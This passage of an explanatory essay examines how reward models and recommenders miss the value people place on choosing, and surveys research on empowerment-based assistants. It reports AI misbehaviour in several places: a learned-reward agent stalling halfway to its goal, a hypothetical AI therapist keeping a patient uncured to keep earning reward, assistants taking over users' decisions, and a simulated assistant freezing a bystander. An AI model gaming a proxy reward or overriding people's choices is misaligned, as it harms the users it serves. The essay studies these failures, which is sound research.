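Giving people what they say they want could narrow their feeds further. Milli and colleagues built each user a new feed from the ten tweets the user liked best out of roughly twenty they had rated. It contained less anger and less partisan content than the engagement feed, but partisan content fell mainly because the new feed had fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. Ranking by stated wants may therefore reduce the influence of users' impulses but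 narrow their feeds more, although a platform with more than twenty tweets to choose from might find some civil ones from opponents.

### People who train the algorithm

Recommenders usually treat a click as a response to the item alone, but people who know that an algorithm is learning from them may also click to influence what it learns. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player to test this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*. All 657 participants they analysed heard randomly chosen songs, so differences in recommendation quality couldn't explain any differences in behaviour.

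Before the main session, some participants read that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others read that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The first group rated 11.7 songs on average and the second 6.4. Separately, half of all participants expected personal recommendations at the end. They rated 3.6 more songs than the other half and skipped more songs within five seconds, apparently giving up some enjoyment to train the algorithm faster.

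A wish to please the researchers may explain some of the participants' behaviour, but not all of it. People who read about listening time gave fewer ratings than people who read nothing about the algorithm, even though their instructions never mentioned ratings.

Nearly half of the participants said they did similar things on real platforms. Some ignored content they liked so they wouldn't get too much of it. Others browsed in private mode, kept separate accounts for different moods or hid their tastes to avoid being pigeonholed.

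Suppose Maya would get 3 points of enjoyment from a cat video, but she expects that watching it will put ten more in her feed, each worth 1 point less to her than what it replaces. She skips it because 3 − 10 is negative. The app wrongly infers that she dislikes cat videos, when she is avoiding how it would react to her watching one. People also skip things because they resent being pushed towards them, and the app records the same skip.

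*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) shows in a mathematical model that users' strategic behaviour can help a platform whose interests are close enough to theirs, but can also distort the platform's data. The paper suggests offering several algorithms and better ways to give feedback. A button for "I like this, but not too often" would let Maya state her preference instead of pretending.

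People will also pay to influence what an AI learns. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects the split, neither gets anything, so rejecting an unfair offer costs money.

In five experiments, participants who knew that their choices would train an AI rejected more unfair offers than participants who didn't. They did so even when they couldn't benefit from the training themselves. They kept rejecting more unfair offers when they played again later, after learning that their choices would no longer train anything. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* reports stakes of $1 to $6 and roughly 200 to 300 people per experiment.

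The researchers didn't ask about motives, so we can't tell whether people wanted to make AI fairer. Kool suggests that the setting may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. A related study, *Do people think fast or slow when training AI*, also concludes that people rely more on intuition when they train an AI. If so, asking people to teach a system could give it more of their impulses, when most designers would hope for fewer.

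The data combine at least two things: what people want for themselves and what they want the system to learn. Suppose someone would ordinarily accept $1 out of $6 but rejects it to teach an AI about fairness. A system that treats the rejection as a personal preference, and then bargains for her, will turn down money she would have accepted. Discarding her choice as noise would also be a mistake, because she may want AI systems to make fair offers. Similarly, someone who hides their tastes to avoid being pigeonholed is expressing a preference about the recommender itself.

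An engineer might try to separate the two by comparing choices that train the system with choices that don't. Treiman and colleagues found that training a system can change how people behave even afterwards, so the comparison has to include people who have never trained it.

Asking for consent doesn't solve the problem either. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), most participants agreed to let their choices train an AI, and most didn't read about how this worked. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. A longer explanation had no more effect than a short one. People who choose to read may already differ from those who don't, but the data still mix two groups who behave differently, and a platform that doesn't record who read the notice can't tell them apart.

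### Controls and feeds without profiling

Many platforms have controls such as a "do not recommend" button, which give more direct evidence of what people want. But Milli and colleagues point out that platforms rarely receive this kind of feedback, so engagement remains the main target for ranking.

Since 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict things about someone, such as their interests. A feed of the latest posts from accounts a person follows is one way to comply.

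A feed like this doesn't predict engagement, so it isn't rewarded for catering to people's impulses or shifting their tastes. It doesn't necessarily widen what people see, since someone who follows only cooking channels will see only cooking.

A platform that offers the alternative must still meet the Act's other duties. In November 2026 the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* announced a case about the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's personalized feed. According to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the Commission thinks TikTok did too little to assess and reduce this risk. It objects that the algorithm treats repeated viewing of weight-loss videos, for example, as a sign of interest and recommends more of them. TikTok disputes the finding, which could lead to a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

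Defenders of personalization reply that most people keep it when they have a choice. The audit of Twitter gives this some indirect support. Although users could already switch to a chronological feed, they spent more time with the engagement feed and rated its tweets slightly higher overall. But these results don't show how many Europeans know about the alternative that the Act guarantees or have used it.

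Even a very low number of switchers would be hard to interpret, because people often keep whatever setting they start with, and some may stay on impulse with a feed they would leave on reflection. A fairer test would start half of a platform's new users on each feed, show everyone how to switch, and see which feed they ended up using. If most people chose personalization from both starting points, that would be much stronger evidence that they prefer it.

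That test would still measure only which feed people prefer, not how much they value being able to switch. Maya might use the personalized feed every day and still object if the app took away the switch.

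## What reward models miss

The comparisons that train reward models don't show how much people value having the choice between the options, and collecting more comparisons doesn't help. A test of which feed people prefer has the same limitation.

### How the value of choosing cancels out

An invented example shows why. Ben, who wanted to book his own hotel, is now ordering dinner through an app. Pasta is worth 5 points to him and soup 4.5. Choosing his own dinner is worth a further c points, whichever dish he picks. When he compares the two dishes, the Bradley–Terry formula gives

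P(pasta) = σ((5 + c) − (4.5 + c)) = σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62

The value of choosing, c, appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. Ben picks pasta 62% of the time whether c is 1, 0, or −1, which would mean he hates choosing. All three attitudes produce the same data, so no number of these comparisons would let an algorithm tell them apart.

Adding the same amount to every score is normally harmless. It matters here because Ben gets the extra points only when he chooses, and the app could also choose for him. If c is 1, the two possibilities look like this:

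| | The app serves pasta | Ben chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Value according to the reward model | 5 | 4.81 |
| Value to Ben | 5 | 5.81 |

The 4.81 is the average of 5 and 4.5, weighted by how often Ben picks each dish. The model scores serving him pasta 0.19 points higher than letting him choose, but Ben prefers choosing by 0.81 points. An app that maximized the learned score would always decide for him, which would be the wrong policy for anyone whose c is above 0.19.

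We calculated these figures as if Ben's soup orders were mistakes. The same formula also fits someone who always picks what he wants, but whose tastes vary from day to day. If his tastes vary in exactly the way that produces the formula, choosing is worth ln(e⁵ + e⁴·⁵), or about 5.47 points, before we add c, because he gets soup on the days when he would enjoy it more. The comparisons therefore don't show whether leaving the choice to Ben makes his dinner worse by 0.19 points or better by 0.47.

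Anything that is the same for every option in a comparison cancels in this way. If Maya likes long lists, that adds the same amount to every hotel on the list. If Daniel dislikes being forecast, that takes the same amount off every room he might book. Pressure towards one option doesn't cancel, so Daniel's resistance to a recommendation could make him seem to prefer the other hotel.

A satisfaction that comes with choosing only one of the options doesn't cancel either, but the model wrongly attributes it to the option itself. Suppose Ben gets 0.3 points more from choosing soup than from choosing pasta, because he is proud of eating lightly. Pasta's lead over soup shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2, and the model records a stronger taste for soup than he has. If the app then chose soup for him, he wouldn't feel that pride.

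### Comparisons that would reveal it

To measure c, an engineer has to compare two options, only one of which lets Ben choose. The app could ask Ben whether he wants it to serve him pasta or to let him pick between pasta and soup. If his soup orders are mistakes and he expects to make them, he will ask to pick with probability σ(4.81 + c − 5), which is 69% if c is 1 and 45% if c is 0. The two attitudes now produce different data.

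However, someone whose tastes vary would ask to pick about 62% of the time even if c were 0, because picking lets him match dinner to his mood. A cleaner test replaces the soup with a dish that Ben would never eat. He then gets pasta whether he picks or not, so mistakes and moods don't matter. He asks to pick with probability σ(c), which is 73% if c is 1 and 50% if c is 0. The delegation experiment also offered control in only one option, and it used lotteries to subtract the value of the outcomes.

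In the cleaner test, picking between pasta and something inedible may hardly feel like choosing. In the hospital survey, support for the longer list was lower when the extra hospital was terrible than when it was mediocre. An engineer would therefore want several versions of the test, with better and worse alternatives.

When the app asks Ben who should choose his dinner, he makes that decision whichever answer he gives, so his answer can't show how much he values making it. Researchers could measure this by randomly assigning people to three groups. The first would be given pasta, the second would choose from a menu of pasta and an inedible dish, and the third would be asked the app's question. Everyone would eat the same dinner, so differences in satisfaction would come from how they got it.

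### Rating answers for other people

The people who label data for chatbots could compare replies that settle a matter with replies that leave it to the user. Suppose a user asks whether to take a job in another city. One reply tells her to take it, while the other sets out the main considerations and asks which matter most to her. Labellers who pick the better reply have the same control over their own lives either way, so valuing that control gives them no reason to prefer either one. They can only guess how much the user would mind having the matter settled for her.

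How to interpret that guess depends on the labeller's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Labellers may extend the designers' judgments to new cases, provide evidence about facts or about what the community thinks, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. If they are extending the designers' judgments, a preference for handing decisions back is company policy. In the other two roles, labellers' own views can count, but those views are still about someone else's decision.

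The labellers' role also affects how developers should check the labels. Developers can compare labellers' answers with the designers' or with one another's. Coyne argues that agreement between labellers is a sensible test when they are judging facts, but not when they represent a population with different views. People can differ over whether they like to be asked without any of them being wrong, so a developer who drops labellers for disagreeing with the rest could be discarding evidence of those differences.

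Coyne mainly recommends splitting labelling into separate dimensions and designing a procedure for each. For the question about the job, career advisers could judge whether a reply is accurate, and a representative sample of the public could say whether they would want a recommendation or a question in the user's place. A single request to pick the better reply mixes these two judgments.

### Fitting people to the formula

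An engineer can also keep the formula and change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tests ways to do this. Participants learned the point values in a simple delivery game, then compared clips of a vehicle's route. The researchers tried to make the participants' answers follow either summed reward or regret (the shortfall from the best possible driving).

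| Intervention | People per group | Answers fitted summed reward better | Answers fitted regret better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant number beside each clip | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training people to work it out | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training them, then switching to a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No significant change |

In the last version, the researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for one group and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for another. The groups were small, but in most cases the researchers also learned better reward functions from the answers to the new questions.

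Training labellers is meant to change how they express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. That is reasonable in a game where points define what is good. Outside a game, nobody can give labellers the true reward function, so nobody can check what the training has removed. Suppose a labeller trained to consider only immediate outcomes approves of a reply that makes the user's decision for her. The engineer can't tell whether the labeller would have approved without the training. The formula would fit the data better, partly because labellers had stopped expressing preferences that it omits.

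The same technique could reveal a neglected preference. For example, asking labellers "Which reply leaves the decision with the user?" would draw their attention to something they usually have no reason to mention. The paper itself suggests collecting several datasets, each aimed at a different model of preference, because each can contain information that the others lack.

### When restraint looks like error

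The data don't capture the value of choosing, but they do reflect Elena's willingness to settle for less, which the learner treats as a lack of rationality. Suppose she books the fine room, scored 9, on 60% of her trips and the plain room, scored 7, on the other 40%, because the plain one is often enough for her. A learner that treats the scores as correct can fit these choices only by lowering β, its measure of how rational she is, to about 0.2.

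A low β inferred from Elena's hotel bookings also affects how the learner interprets her other choices. Suppose it next watches her choose between two flats, believing that one is 2 points better for her but that it is equally likely to be either. Her choice would make the learner 88% confident that she had picked the better flat if β were 1, but only 60% confident if β were 0.2. Her restraint about hotels makes her choice of home look like poor evidence of what she wants, which gives a helper more reason to overrule her. Describing the options in more detail, as with Sen's polite guest, helps only if the engineer already knows Elena's motive.

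We might hope that a learner could separate restraint from error by watching for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it can't do so from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a pair. One half is a reward function, and the other is a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the behaviour. Any reward function at all will fit it, given a suitable planner. For Elena, these pairs all fit perfectly:

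- She wants exactly what she does, and she is perfectly rational.
- She wants the opposite of what she does, and she reliably picks whatever is worst for her.
- She wants nothing, and her planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward.

Scientists usually rule out silly explanations by preferring simple ones. That fails here because each of these pairs needs only a description of Elena's behaviour and a few extra lines, while a sensible account of her tastes and biases would take longer to write down. Reversing both the wants and the planner in any sensible account also produces another account of about the same length that fits the same behaviour. The proof holds even if the learner knows what she would do in every possible situation.

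The proof therefore also applies to the tests that seemed to settle the question. If Elena turns down a free swap to the fine room, or Ben gives up points to pick his own dinner, a learner can still attribute the choice to a bias. The proof also applies if we ask them for their reasons, since their answers are behaviour too.

Better comparisons can stop c from cancelling, but separating values from mistakes requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want, or what counts as reasonable, that no observation can supply. One example is that when someone turns down a free improvement after seeing both options, the refusal reflects what they want. People use assumptions like this every day to judge one another's motives, and their judgments often agree. The proof leaves open whether such assumptions are reliable. It shows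 only that an engineer who hasn't written any down is still relying on some. The standard method assumes that departures from the best option are noise.

### Treating means as ends

A learner can also notice that someone values options and misunderstand why. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) introduces the problem with Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. An assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes them, but look for a healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and wants to be healthy.

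Marklund and colleagues define the reward of a state as how good it is in itself, while its value also includes what it is likely to lead to. People who compare clips of behaviour consider where each clip is heading, which the summed-reward model ignores. They prove that if people compare single steps from the same starting point, the learned reward function equals the value function plus a constant, so everything useful looks good in itself.

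A small example shows how much damage an error in a learned reward function can do. A machine waits in an ordinary state worth 0 points. On each step it has a 1% chance of moving to an intermediate state worth −1. From there it can stay put or go on to the goal, worth 100 points, after which it returns to the ordinary state. Suppose the learned reward function is correct except for the intermediate state, which it scores at 5 instead of −1.

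| What the machine does | Learned reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Goes on to the goal whenever it can | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Stays in the intermediate state | 5 | −1 |

A machine that maximizes the learned reward will stop halfway to the goal and stay there, which is the worst possible outcome. The danger is greatest when the goal is hard to reach again and the means to it are easy to repeat.

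Keeping options open often fits that description. Suppose a house-hunter keeps two offers open while she decides. She will move in only once, but she can keep negotiating for as long as the sellers allow it. An agent that learned from her choices that open offers are good in themselves might keep both open and never sign for either house.

Marklund and colleagues describe a similar failure in a video game, where an agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key. The reward function it had learned from human feedback gave it points for being at the top of the ladder, so it stayed there. In their more worrying, hypothetical case, an AI therapist earns reward each time a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. It might never help the patient resist for longer, because a cured patient would stop coming. The proof that mixing up means and ends leads to the worst possible result covers only the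 small example, and the researchers expect real reward functions to mix the two less neatly.

An engineer can also make the opposite mistake of treating every liking for options as a means. Maya partly values a long list of hotels for its own sake, but this engineer would let the system shorten her list as soon as it could predict her choice. The test with a dish that Ben would never eat also helps here, because an option that nobody will use can't be a means to a better dinner.

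### How assistants behave

None of this proves that real chatbots take too many decisions away from people, because developers also use other training methods. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how 25 language models behaved in situations relevant to human agency, defined as the capacity to deliberately shape one's future through action. One language model wrote and filtered the test messages, leaving 500 for each of six behaviours. Another graded the replies, deducting points from 10 for each fault.

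| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value ahead of something like money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a passage | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
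| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a close personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

The test of value manipulation is the closest to Elena's case. In it, the user cares about something odd, such as palindromes, and would accept less of what most people want in order to get it. A reply loses points if it steers the user back towards the conventional benefit. Meta's models averaged 56.2% on this test and Anthropic's 25.1%, although Anthropic's were the most supportive of agency overall.

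On important decisions, Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% and xAI's 17.8%. The typical reply expressed hesitation but still recommended a course of action. Every user in this test had asked the assistant to decide and had given a reason, such as stress, so a model scores high by declining to make a decision the user wanted to hand over. That protects users who would later regret handing it over, but frustrates those who have thought it through and want to be rid of the burden.

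People disagree about such cases. When 468 people graded a sample of 900 replies, the agreement between one person and the average of the others was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The language model's agreement with the average person was higher, at 0.58. Sturgeon and colleagues call the benchmark a diagnostic tool and warn developers against maximizing its scores.

The models in that study are now more than a year old, but later results also raise concerns. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) reports relatively low scores for user agency, especially for avoiding intrusion on people's planning and for giving information while preserving their autonomy. It tested models through developers' interfaces, so it didn't cover the learning modes that some products offer.

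Benchmarks use invented users, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers used Claude models to look for three risks: that users would come to believe something false, hand over a moral judgment, or hand over an action that ought to express their own values. Each risk was severe in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. At least one was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% for software. Some people had Claude script every message to someone they were dating. A few who sent such messages regretted it and told Claude that "it wasn't me".

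Sharma and colleagues call someone disempowered if their beliefs are false, or if their judgments or actions don't fit their values. Deferring to an assistant doesn't count in itself. If an assistant wrote exactly the letter Ben would have written, it wouldn't disempower him by this definition, though he might still mind not having written it. Ben could also refuse to send the letter, but as *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out, having the final say over whether to use something an AI has made doesn't by itself give a person control over what it does.

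The study also shows how user ratings could mislead a reward model. Among more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. When there were signs that users had actually judged or acted against their own values, the share was much smaller than average, often because the users had expressed regret. But when there were signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs, the share was still above average.

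This suggests that people like having things settled for them and sometimes regret it later, too late for a quick rating to record the regret. The evidence is limited because each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows what the same users would have thought of a reply that left the decision to them. Sharma and colleagues also consider the possibility that people have a robust desire to defer, and for users who do, a thumbs-up accurately records what they want.

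Finally, they tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the assistant to take over, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the answer the reward model scored highest from larger and larger samples. Increasing the sample size barely changed how often the selected answer encouraged disempowerment. Cancellation can't explain this, because answers in which the assistant took over were competing directly with answers in which it handed the matter back. The reward model could have favoured either kind, but it didn't do so consistently. Perhaps the people behind its training data disagreed, or gave convenience and autonomy about equal weight. The grading was also noisy, and two answers with the same advice sometimes got different verdicts because one included a phrase like "you know best".

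### What a better dataset would need

Defenders of reward models can reply that the method doesn't prevent a model from learning these preferences. A reward model scores text, including replies that ask a question, offer alternatives or leave a decision to the user. If people prefer such replies, the model can learn to score them highly, especially if it is given the whole conversation and not just one answer.

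This is a good reply, and the benchmark partly supports it. On asking clarifying questions, 12 of the older models scored under 10%, while four of the newest scored between 62% and 81%. On maintaining social boundaries, Claude 3.5 models scored around 90%, but Claude 4 models scored only between 12% and 24%. Developers can evidently train these behaviours into a model and later lose them. But a model that asks more questions hasn't necessarily learned how much anyone values being asked. To learn that, it needs data that most developers don't collect. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* notes that even judgments of conversations with several turns are not yet widely used for training.

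The dataset would have to compare replies that make a decision for the user with replies that leave it to them, including cases where the assistant already knows what the user would pick. Otherwise the reward model could learn to reward questions only for the information they provide, and an assistant trained on its scores would stop asking as its predictions improved. The dataset would also need conversations in which questions annoyed people. Questions are easy to repeat, so a reward model that scored asking as good in itself could produce an assistant that keeps asking and never helps.

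The judgments should come from the people whose decisions are at stake, and the reward model needs some information about who they are. Suppose half the diners who use Ben's app share his c of 1, while the other half hate choosing and have a c of −1. The average is 0, so a model with one score for everybody will favour serving them all pasta. That suits the second half, but leaves each person in the first half 0.81 points worse off. What is being decided also matters, since people cared far more about having the final say over a date than over an investment.

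Some of the judgments would have to come later, after any regret has had time to appear. Sharma and colleagues suggest training on long-term outcomes and having assistants occasionally check in with users. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes warning signs that a developer could track over months, such as fewer attempts to do things alone and repeated delegation of decisions that the user could reasonably make. These signs are ambiguous without the user's account. Someone who no longer writes her own letters may have lost confidence in her writing, or may never have liked writing letters.

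## Making freedom of choice part of the objective

Better data help only if the reward model takes the relevant information as input. A model that scores only the dinner can't give Ben extra points for having chosen it himself. Engineers can change this by describing outcomes more fully, by rewarding the system for what people are able to do, or by keeping the system from settling on a goal too early.

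### Describing the outcome more fully

An enriched reward scores a record of how an outcome came about, along with the outcome itself. The four travellers need different things in that record:

| What the traveller wants | What the record must include | A possible term in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maya wants a long list | Which hotels she could have booked | 0.02 points for each acceptable hotel |
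| Ben wants to choose | Who made the final choice | 1 point if Ben did |
| Elena wants to be free to settle for less | The standard she set, and whether the agent kept searching after meeting it | Minus 3 points if the agent did |
| Daniel wants nobody to press or predict him | Any pressure or forecast, and how the website used it | Minus 1 point for pressure, minus 0.5 for a forecast |

With these terms, the dinner app would score letting Ben choose at 5.81 and serving him pasta at 5, so it would give him the menu. If Elena's agent had kept searching to find the fine room, that room's score would drop from 9 to 6, below the plain room's 7.

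A record of events isn't always enough. To tell Ruth's flat-gift AI from the AI with an exact target, the record must also include what each would have given her if she had earned less. An engineer can add this information only if they can test how the helper responds.

The extra detail also takes more data to learn. A site with ten hotels needs ten scores if only the hotel matters. Suppose the record also says whether the list was long, whether the guest made the choice, whether there was pressure and whether there was a forecast. If each of these four facts is worth the same for every hotel, the model has 14 numbers to learn. If the effect of each fact depends on the other facts and on the hotel, it could have 160. Recording the exact list would give 5,120 combinations of hotel and list, because each hotel can appear on 512 different lists. The 14-number version is probably too simple for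 a system that handles many kinds of decision, because having the final say matters more in some than in others.

Worse, the version with exact lists can explain anything Maya does as a taste for a particular list. The same problem came up with the polite guest and the cake. An engineer can guard against it by fitting a simpler model on some lists and checking its predictions on others.

A system that maximizes the enriched reward may also find trivial ways to earn the new points. The app could collect Ben's point for choosing by asking him to pick a napkin. It could also skip asking him when another option scores higher. If a dish worth 7 points to Ben were about to sell out before he could reply, the app would order it without asking, because 7 is more than 5.81. Anyone who thinks Ben's say shouldn't be traded off against other points would want a side constraint, which limits how the app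 may act, rather than another term in the reward.

### Whether a learner would consider autonomy at all

Engineers might prefer a system that learns for itself which facts matter. It can do so only if those facts are in its hypothesis space, the set of explanations it can consider. On an online forum, one researcher wanted a reason to believe that this space would include a preference for autonomy. Another replied that a useful system must already be able to predict people's judgments about unfamiliar plans, and argued that a system able to learn abstract preferences in general would learn this one too. Without that ability, its predictions would be wrong. The first researcher largely agreed, but still saw a problem for systems designed to learn only fairly concrete preferences.

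The reply is persuasive when the model is a large language model, because its training text contains many complaints about bossy helpers. But a model can learn that people value choosing without learning how much Ben values it. Its predictions about pasta and soup could be right either way, so they wouldn't show whether it had learned this about Ben.

### Measuring what a person can affect

Another approach avoids learning what people want. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined empowerment as the maximum mutual information between someone's actions and the later state of the world:

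empowerment = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the later state S, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains after an observer learns the actions A. The difference is how much the observer learns about S from the actions. The maximum covers every way of assigning probabilities to the available actions, including ways the person would never adopt.

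If someone picks at random among eight doors that each reliably lead to a different room, all eight rooms are equally likely, so H(S) is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Learning which door they took removes all of an observer's uncertainty about the room, so their empowerment is 3 bits. If every door led to a random room, knowing the door would reveal nothing about the room, and their empowerment would be 0. If each door led to the right room 90% of the time and otherwise to one of the other seven at random, it would be about 2.25 bits.

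When outcomes are deterministic, H(S | A) is always 0, and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. It therefore ranks situations by counting reachable states, as Pattanaik and Xu's rule ranks menus by counting options, except that two actions leading to the same state count only once. Empowerment doesn't depend on how good the states are, so a choice among eight filthy hostels has the same value, 3 bits, as a choice among eight good hotels.

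Empowerment captures who controls the result, which a count of the options leaves out. Ben has 1 bit of empowerment if he picks between two hotels, and none if an agent picks from fifty and ignores what he does. Ruth's empowerment depends on how we describe the later state. If the state includes only her total, the top-up AI leaves her with no empowerment up to $1,000,000. If it also includes whether she worked for the money, she keeps 1 bit from the choice between work and idleness. Daniel's countdown clock doesn't change his empowerment, since he can still do everything he could before.

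### Assistants that maximize empowerment

The attraction for engineers is that an assistant can clear someone's way without knowing where they are going. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, tested this on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the person's goal. These are the results of 100 trials with the person in the centre and a block on each side:

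| How the assistant decides | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, neither correct | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference worked best when the assistant had a short, correct list of goals. Otherwise, the assistant sometimes pushed a block onto the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clues, and neither made progress. The empowerment assistant avoided this problem but took longer.

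Du and colleagues also had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a difficult video game about landing a spacecraft. A copilot program that couldn't see the landing site adjusted the players' controls. True empowerment took too long to compute, so the researchers gave the copilot a bonus based on how widely the craft's final positions varied across ten random simulations. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the bonus. They also rated their control higher with the bonus, at 4.7 out of 7 compared with 3.6, but this difference wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions.

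When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft can go almost anywhere until it lands. The same problem arises with any commitment. A house-hunter with two open offers has 1 bit of control over where she will live until she signs for one of the houses. A helper that adds up her bits day by day scores 1 if she signs today and 30 if it can delay her for a month.

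*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives a more serious example. A couple who have a child can travel to far fewer places on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages them from having children. Parents may value the commitment partly because they can't undo it, but a measure of open options counts that permanence only as a loss.

The 2024 paper made empowerment practical in more complex settings by replacing the maximum mutual information with "effective empowerment", the mutual information under the person's actual behaviour. It proves that, for a long enough horizon, the square root of effective empowerment is at most β/e times the reward a noisily rational person earns on average, where e is about 2.72. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees at least some average reward. The proof assumes that the person can reach every state and that their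 possible goals are spread evenly over all states, and it does not guarantee any reward for a particular person with particular goals.

In a simulated cooking game with three kitchens, the new method scored 72, 8.4 and 91, compared with 59, 6.0 and 69 for an assistant that moved at random. The 2020 method scored lower than the random assistant in all three kitchens. Both the cook and the assistant were computer programs.

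Using actual behaviour makes empowerment easier to compute, but it also removes the value of options a person will not take. Filthy hostels no longer add anything if Maya never stays in them, but neither do the forty good hotels she would have turned down. If she always books the top hotel, her choice carries no information, so she has 0 bits whether the list has fifty hotels or ten. She would score higher by tossing a coin between two of them.

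### Leaving the important decisions to the programmer

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. They reasoned that predictable text gives the writer little influence over the finished program, so the assistant should write that text and stop when a real decision comes up. Training works like this:

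1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Ask a language model how likely each following token (a word or part of a word) is, and multiply the probabilities together as the text continues.
3. Stop just before the product falls below a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to suggest the text up to that point, and nothing more.

Suppose the threshold is 80% and the next four tokens have probabilities of 98%, 97%, 95% and 40%. The running products are 98%, 95%, 90% and 36%, so the assistant learns to suggest three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

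In simulations with a language model as the programmer, assistants trained this way raised the programmer's success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% over a baseline that learned from the same programs without the stopping rule. Ellis and colleagues then asked 18 people to solve a programming problem with two assistants, one trained this way and the other an untrained model that could suggest up to 20 tokens. The participants weren't told which was which.

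| | Empowerment assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 44 | 82 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |
| People who would enjoy using it more | 14 of 18 | 4 of 18 |

This is good evidence that programmers like an assistant that stops its suggestions at the right point. It is weaker evidence about empowerment, because the preferred assistant also interrupted less often and made shorter suggestions. Participants might have liked any assistant that made equally few and short suggestions as much. The method also measures the programmer's influence indirectly, using the unpredictability of the next token, which is a rough upper limit on that influence.

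The rule also assumes that people don't mind giving up predictable choices. That is probably true of closing brackets, but a dinner app that followed the rule would order Ben's pasta as soon as it could predict his order, even though he values choosing it. Ellis and colleagues suggest extending the method to assistants that act for a person whenever the person's next action is predictable, where the assumption would matter much more.

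### Helping one person at another's cost

An assistant that increases one person's options can reduce someone else's. A manager's scheduling assistant might keep reserving the best meeting rooms, for example, leaving the rest of the team with nowhere to meet. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this on small grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant trained to help only the user. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's effective empowerment was lower than it would have been with an assistant that acted at random. Each row of the table covers 100 random layouts:

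| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered by an empowerment maximizer | Bystander disempowered by a goal-inferring assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

One assistant stayed on the bystander's goal because no other position was better for its objective. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because opening the corner would never help the user, though neither assistant was hostile.

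The results are stronger evidence against serving a single person than against empowerment. Maximizing empowerment was no worse than inferring the user's goal when the assistant could do little, and much better when it could do a lot. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The percentages measure how often bystanders lost influence but not how much they lost, and the simulated bystanders never learned to work around the assistant.

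In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Across 106 layouts where the one-sided assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals, and the method doesn't specify how much weight each person should get.

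### Counting the goals people can reach

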